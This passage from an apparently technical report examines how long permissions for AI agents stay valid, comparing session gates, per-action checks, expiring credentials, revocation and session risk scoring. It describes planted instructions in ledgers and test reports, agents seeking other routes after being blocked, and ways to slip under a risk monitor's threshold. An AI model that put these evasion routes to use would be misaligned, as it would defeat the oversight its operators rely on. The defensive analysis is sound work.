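An agent's own checks can also go out of date. The deployment agent might read that version 4.2 passed its tests, but if a colleague then rebuilds 4.2 before the release, customers get an untested build. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, wrote 66 realistic tasks to measure such cases. They tried three remedies: rewriting the user's prompt, monitoring the checked facts for changes, and fusing tools so that less can happen between the check and the action. Together these cut the rate of vulnerable runs from 12% to 8%. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey from July, found only one other paper on the subject. That paper reported the same fault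 in ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

A permission granted at a session gate usually stops being valid because its basis has changed. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) relates the reuse of an old decision to the classic problem, and lists changes to the model, its memory, the chain of delegation and the phase of the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this loss of validity *authorization decay*. A tool call that is valid as the first step of a task may be invalid as the fiftieth, even if the agent's token has not expired.

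### Authorisation during use

Access-control theory addressed how long a permission stays valid long before AI agents. In 2004, Park and Sandhu observed in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* that classic access control checks a request and then lets the access continue without further checks. They proposed a broader model, usage control, which treats access as extending over time.

Park and Sandhu's model separates *pre-authorisation*, which happens before someone exercises a right, from *ongoing authorisation*, which happens continuously or periodically while they exercise it. A session gate is pre-authorisation. Their example of ongoing authorisation is to keep checking whether the permission has been revoked, and to end access immediately if it has. They noted that developers rarely implemented this.

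The same division applies to two other kinds of requirement. *Obligations* are things the user must do, such as accepting terms. *Conditions* are facts about the surroundings, such as the time of day or whether the system is under attack. A release freeze is a condition, so under this model a company could check it before the run, during the run or both.

The model also distinguishes facts that only an administrator can change from facts that the access itself changes, such as prepaid credit for a music service, which falls as the customer listens. The employee's team membership is something only an administrator can change. Whether the run has read text from outside the company would change through the run's own actions, and a check needs that fact to respond to the planted instruction.

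Park and Sandhu combined the possible timings of decisions and updates and kept 16 combinations as useful. One combination they rejected makes the decision only before use but updates facts during use. Without a later decision, an updated fact can affect only the next request. Similarly, in the billing release, the software can record that the agent has read a stranger's text, but that record doesn't protect the current run unless a later check reads it.

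### What NIST means by "per session"

*Zero Trust Architecture*, NIST's guidance on zero trust (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), says that systems should grant access per session. It allows the evaluation to have happened "sometime recently" rather than directly before the session. A company might cite this guidance to defend a single check at the start.

But a session in that guidance is a connection between somebody and one resource, and permission to use one resource does not automatically extend to another. The deployment agent uses a test server, a release system and a monitoring service, so it would need at least three approvals under that guidance, which is much stricter than one approval for the whole run.

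Rose and colleagues also expect the evaluation to continue throughout the session. Policy can require a new check after a set time, when the user requests a new resource or changes one, or when their activity looks abnormal. If the policy engine withdraws its approval, the enforcement point closes the connection. How often to check is a compromise between security, availability, usability and cost.

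Rose and colleagues use an airport to illustrate the danger of checking too rarely. Everyone who has passed the security checkpoint can walk around the departure area, and staff give them all the level of trust the checkpoint established. Rose and colleagues call this area an *implicit trust zone* and want it to be as small as possible. If a company checks an agent only at the session gate, the whole run is an implicit trust zone, however long it lasts.

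### The case for checking every action

The most direct challenge to session gates is Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, published by the network company Cloudflare. Under its first rule, "Do not trust the run," permission for one action does not carry over to the next. Software outside the model checks each action against the agent's identity, its task and the sensitive resources the run has already touched.

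The model's main addition is the *Trust Ratchet*, which can remove a run's permissions but never restore them. An administrator lists in advance which events trigger it and which permissions each one removes. Silverlock's example is a finance agent that every night compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers. For up to ten minutes, the run may fetch the report, read the ledgers, contact the processor's support desk and post a summary in a fixed format to one internal channel.

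When the report arrives, the software withholds it from the model until it has removed the run's access to the processor and the support desk and every enforcement point has confirmed the change. If one doesn't respond, the report stays blocked. Once all have confirmed, the agent gets the report and reads the ledgers. One ledger entry contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The software refuses when the agent tries to do this.

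The support desk was on the list of permitted actions when the run started, so a session gate would have allowed this leak, even if the gate had run a second time. The ratchet stops the leak because its check depends on what the agent has read.

Silverlock concedes that broad rules will also block harmless work, such as a genuine support request after the agent has read the report. The ratchet is also designed mainly to prevent leaks, and it does not quite suit the billing release, because an agent that lost the right to release software by reading a test report could never finish its job. A company could instead split the work into two runs. One would read the report and return only "pass" or "fail", and the other would hold the release credential and never read free text. A forged report could still turn a "fail" into a "pass", but it could not introduce a rollback.

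A 2026 demonstration described by HackerNoon modifies the open-source agent OpenClaw so that its loop sends every proposed tool call to a policy engine that uses Cedar. If Cedar denies a call, the agent receives the reason, and sometimes a hint about what Cedar would allow, then makes a new plan and continues the run.

If Cedar refuses the billing release because nobody has approved it yet, an agent doing legitimate work can ask for approval instead of crashing. But an agent following a planted instruction gets the same hints. The agents in Trajectory Labs' tests kept looking for another route after each block, so the policies have to cover every route to the forbidden result. HackerNoon describes the demonstration's policies as simple and not ready for production, and reports no measurements, so the demonstration shows only that the design can be built.

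Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give the theoretical argument. They define the context of an agent's action at step *t* as

*C<sub>t</sub>* = (*p*, *Tr*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *M<sub>t</sub>*, *E<sub>t</sub>*, *S*<sub>auth,*t*</sub>, *G*)

where:

- *p* is the user's prompt
- *Tr*<sub>*t*−1</sub> is the record of earlier actions and their results
- *M<sub>t</sub>* is the agent's memory
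- *E<sub>t</sub>* is the state of the environment
- *S*<sub>auth,*t*</sub> is the set of sources, such as logged-in users, that the system has authenticated
- *G* is the set of permissions

An action is secure only if it serves the task, the task is authorised, the instruction came from an authenticated source, and information flows only where the permissions allow. Each step adds to the record of actions, so the context keeps changing. Siu and colleagues conclude that a system must verify security continuously, and add that a violation at one step corrupts the context for later ones.

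The argument is sound within its limits, but the checks it calls for may not be possible to build. To decide whether an instruction came from an authenticated source, the software must identify which of the model's inputs caused the action. Siu and colleagues assume ideal functions that can do this, but say that perfect versions may not exist. Their formula also gives *G* no time index, so it treats the permissions as fixed and covers the planted instruction better than the employee's move to another team.

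### What a check at the start still does

The Agent Access Model also has a check at the start, which this report calls a session gate. Before any of the agent's logic runs, the check intersects the approved template for the task with the permissions of the caller and the agent. The result limits what the agent may do for the whole run, and the run gets a short-lived credential within that limit. A run whose inputs nobody has classified starts with fewer permissions or not at all.

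The case for session gates is therefore that the start check limits which runs and credentials exist, while the action checks govern what those runs do. If the gate refuses to start the billing release, there is no production credential to steal. Limiting runs and credentials matters because action checks protect only the routes that pass through them. Silverlock's guarantee depends on the agent having no way around the checks, and Irregular's evaluations had an open network that nobody knew about. A start check can look for such a route, which a check on tool calls isn't designed to do.

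Even the sharpest critic of the start check includes one, so a company needs one. How much checking it needs after that depends on the run. An agent that summarises public documents for one minute, with no credentials, gains little from a policy decision on every call. A six-hour run with access to production could do a lot of damage even after starting correctly.

It also assumes that the ceiling is low. If the template for the billing release permits everything the deployment agent can do, the start check controls who may use the agent but hardly limits what the agent can do during the run. Low ceilings are practical for repetitive work, such as the nightly ledger comparison, but much harder to set for exploratory work.

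Checking each action doesn't remove the gap between check and use either. If the software approves "release 4.2" and something changes the version number before the command goes out, the software releases a version it didn't approve. Silverlock therefore requires the software to freeze the complete request, check it and execute that same request.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) goes further with a permission that works only once. The permission specifies the operation, the expiry time and the policy version, and the software uses it up immediately before the action. Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised action in 400 test runs with coding agents, but the agents safely completed the task in only 231 of them (58%). The other 169 runs can't all be attributed to the checks, because poor work and output that the software couldn't read also counted as failures.

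### Expiring permissions

Several options fall between one check per run and one check per action, and they take less work than checking every action. The table compares how they would handle the two problems at ten o'clock, assuming each check reads current records.

| Method | When the team change takes effect | Does it respond to the planted instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| Check at the start only | Not during this run | No |
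| Ten-minute credential | Within ten minutes | Only if renewal considers what the agent has read |
| New check on resume or handoff | At the next pause or handoff, if there is one | Only if the new check considers it |
| Version number on each permission | At the next action | Only if reading the report changes the run's permissions |
| Check on every action | At the next action | Only if the policy covers what the agent has read |

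Expiry is the simplest way to limit how long a permission lasts. The run gets a credential that lasts ten minutes, and the software repeats the check before renewing it. If a manager removes the employee's rights at a random moment, the old credential keeps working for five minutes on average and ten at most. In Silverlock's design, renewal cannot restore a permission that the ratchet has removed or extend the maximum length of the task. Without that maximum, a run could keep renewing its credential all night.

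Frequent renewal makes it more likely that an outage will interrupt the work. With ten-minute credentials, a six-hour run needs 35 renewals. If each has an independent 0.5% chance of failing, about 16% of six-hour runs will have at least one failure (1 − 0.995<sup>35</sup>). The software can reduce this risk by requesting a new credential after five minutes, which leaves another five for retries.

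The expiry time is set in advance, though, and the task may end sooner or later than planned. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that a token can outlast its task. If the billing release finishes in two minutes, the software should cancel the token then. A token can also expire halfway through the work, and whoever renews it may have forgotten what it was for.

Asking a person to approve every renewal makes this worse. The same paper warns that people tire of frequent requests and grant broad "remember my approval" permissions. Silverlock compares this with User Account Control in Windows, which asked for confirmation so often that users clicked through without reading. Software should handle routine renewals, and people should decide only when something has changed.

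### Checking again on resume and handoff

In CNOE's draft, the permission check happens again when a paused run resumes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a check at every privileged action, especially at handoffs, delays, retries and changes of context. At each of these moments, either time has passed or a different agent is about to act.

Handoffs also make work harder to stop. Suppose the deployment agent has started the database specialist, and the employee cancels the deployment agent. The specialist may keep running with nobody watching it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* says that the signal to stop should pass down from parent to child. Short-lived credentials are a useful backup in case the signal gets lost, because the specialist can't change anything once its own credential expires.

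Event-based checks do nothing in a long run that never pauses or hands over work. If the billing release runs from nine to three without pausing, a check on resume never happens. A company should therefore also set permissions to expire.

### Revocation

An administrator who learns of a problem may not want to wait for a credential to expire. *Revocation* withdraws a permission early, but it works only if news of it reaches the enforcement point.

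*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a version number, called an *authority epoch*, that goes up whenever the run's effective permissions change. Each authorisation carries the number that was current when the policy engine issued it, and the enforcement point rejects any whose number is no longer current. If the employee leaves the release team while the instruction "release 4.2" is waiting in a queue, the number goes up and the queued instruction no longer works. The enforcement point also rejects an authorisation if somebody has altered an important detail of the action since the policy engine issued it.

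If the records change but the resulting permissions don't, the number stays the same. For example, an employee who moves between two teams that are both allowed to release software keeps working without interruption. But the enforcement point needs the current number for every action, so this design loses some of the independence from the policy engine that makes a ten-minute credential attractive.

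Even immediate revocation may come too late. Zhou and Zhang explain that its effect depends on how far the operation has gone. Before the release command goes out, revocation stops the release. During the release, it may leave the billing service half updated. Afterwards, it changes nothing for customers, and the team needs a valid credential to roll the version back. Revocation also can't recall information that the agent has already sent.

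Sometimes nobody knows how far the operation has gone, for example when the agent sends the release command and gets no reply before a time limit. Ordinary software repeats the identical request with the same identifier, so that the receiving system can ignore the duplicate. An agent may instead make a new plan, change the arguments or split the request in two, and the receiving system then can't detect the duplicate. The software controlling the agent should query the release system before it lets the agent try again or treats the revocation as complete.

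Delegation makes all of this harder. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) is about revoking permissions when an agent has passed work to others and some of it runs in the background. Standard methods for agents are still being worked out.

### How soon Claude Code picks up a new policy

A company can also change its policy while sessions are open. A failed settings fetch at startup is one way for Claude Code to miss the current policy, and a session that stays open for a long time is another. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, in its edition of August 2026, gives the schedule on which a running session picks up changes, which depends on how the company delivers its settings:

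- **Anthropic's servers:** every hour
- **Device management software:** every 30 minutes
- **A file on the computer:** whenever the file changes

If an administrator saves a release freeze on the server at 10:05, a session that last checked at 10:00 won't receive it until 11:00, by which time several releases could have gone out.

Some changes take longer than an hour to take effect. According to Anthropic, a new default model or the removal of an environment variable applies only at the next launch. In an interactive session, a change to a hook also takes effect only after the developer accepts it in a dialog. A company that delivers its gate as a hook from the server therefore depends on employees to accept each new version.

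Anthropic warns that a session left open for weeks can still lag behind a new policy. Administrators can set a minimum version of Claude Code, but this prevents older versions from starting and does not end sessions already running. An old session presumably also ignores settings its version doesn't support. A session running a version earlier than 2.1.295 would have no `onFailure` setting, so its gate would still fail open after the administrator turned that setting on.

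Some controls affect sessions that are already running. If an organisation's owner turns off Claude Code's Remote Control feature, connected sessions on version 2.1.286 or later disconnect at their next policy refresh, which happens about once an hour.

A company can avoid most of the delay by keeping facts that change quickly out of the settings. If the gate's hook queries a policy engine on every prompt, an administrator can record the freeze there and it will apply to the next prompt in every session. The hook rarely has to change. An agent that works for hours on one prompt would still miss the freeze, so the hook that runs before each tool call should make the same query. Companies should also restart long-lived sessions on a schedule, for instance every night.

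### Session Risk Memory

Checks on individual actions can miss an attack spread over many of them. An agent might query a customer table, make a local copy, compress it and upload it, and each step could look like ordinary work. *Session Risk Memory (SRM)* (Chitan, 2026) proposes a running risk score for the whole session to catch such attacks.

The score builds on Chitan's earlier gate, ILION, which judges each action separately. ILION turns an action into 21 numbers based on keywords, compares them with the agent's role and blocks the action if any of four safety scores is too low. SRM takes ILION's risk score for each action and subtracts a baseline that it learns from the first three turns. If *r* is the remainder, or zero when the remainder is negative, the session's score *R* changes at each turn as follows:

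*R*<sub>new</sub> = 0.75 *R*<sub>old</sub> + 0.25 *r*

SRM flags the session once *R* reaches 0.20. If every action after the baseline scores 0.4 above it, *R* rises from 0 to 0.10, then 0.175, then 0.23, so SRM flags the session on the third action. If every action scores 0.2 above the baseline, *R* gets close to the threshold but never reaches it. An attacker could keep every action less than 0.2 above the baseline, or raise the baseline by starting with risky-looking work.

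Chitan tested the system on 80 invented sessions of six or seven turns, half of them harmless and half attacks. The attacks were slow theft of data (16 sessions), gradual gains in permissions (11) and gradual neglect of approval rules (13).

| | ILION alone | ILION with SRM |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5% | 0% |
| F1 score | 0.9756 | 1.0000 |
| Average turn of detection | 4.05 | 4.45 |

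The F1 score combines the share of attacks a system detects with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. SRM added a median of 240 microseconds per turn, far too little for a user to notice. This figure is easy to believe because the method needs only a few lines of arithmetic.

The accuracy figures are much weaker evidence. They differ only because ILION flagged two of the 40 harmless sessions and SRM flagged none. A system that wrongly flags 5% of harmless sessions in the long run would still flag none in a sample of 40 about 13% of the time. SRM's result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 7%.

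The reported result also contradicts the method. Chitan describes a combined system that blocks a session if ILION blocks any action *or* if SRM's score reaches the threshold. Adding a second reason to block can't remove a false alarm, so the two harmless sessions should still be counted as false alarms. It can't delay detection either, yet the average detection turn went up. Most likely, the right-hand column describes SRM's decisions alone. A company that built the combined system as described would get a false-alarm rate of at least the original 5%. The averages for the three kinds of attack also don't match the overall average, because they imply detection at about turn 4.8.

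The benchmark can't test the claim that motivates the method, because ILION, which checks individual actions, detected all 40 attacks on its own. SRM detected only 5 of them earlier than ILION did. On slow theft of data, the kind of attack it seems best suited to, SRM took until turn 5.2 on average, compared with 3.9 for ILION. In a session of six or seven turns, that delay could give the agent time to copy the data.

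SRM was supposed to include a measure of how far each action departs from the session so far, but the keyword numbers make almost any two actions look completely different, so Chitan gave this measure a weight of zero. The rest of SRM is a moving average of ILION's scores, which depend on the words in each action. SRM is therefore closer to a content filter that also takes earlier actions into account than to a check on anyone's permissions.

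Chitan wrote the sessions in a format designed to suit ILION and reports no separate set for choosing the thresholds, so the results may not carry over to other agents. A more useful test would use sessions from real agents, most of them harmless and some hundreds of turns long, and include attacks that ILION misses. Chitan has published the benchmark data, so other researchers could at least find out which rule produced the figures.
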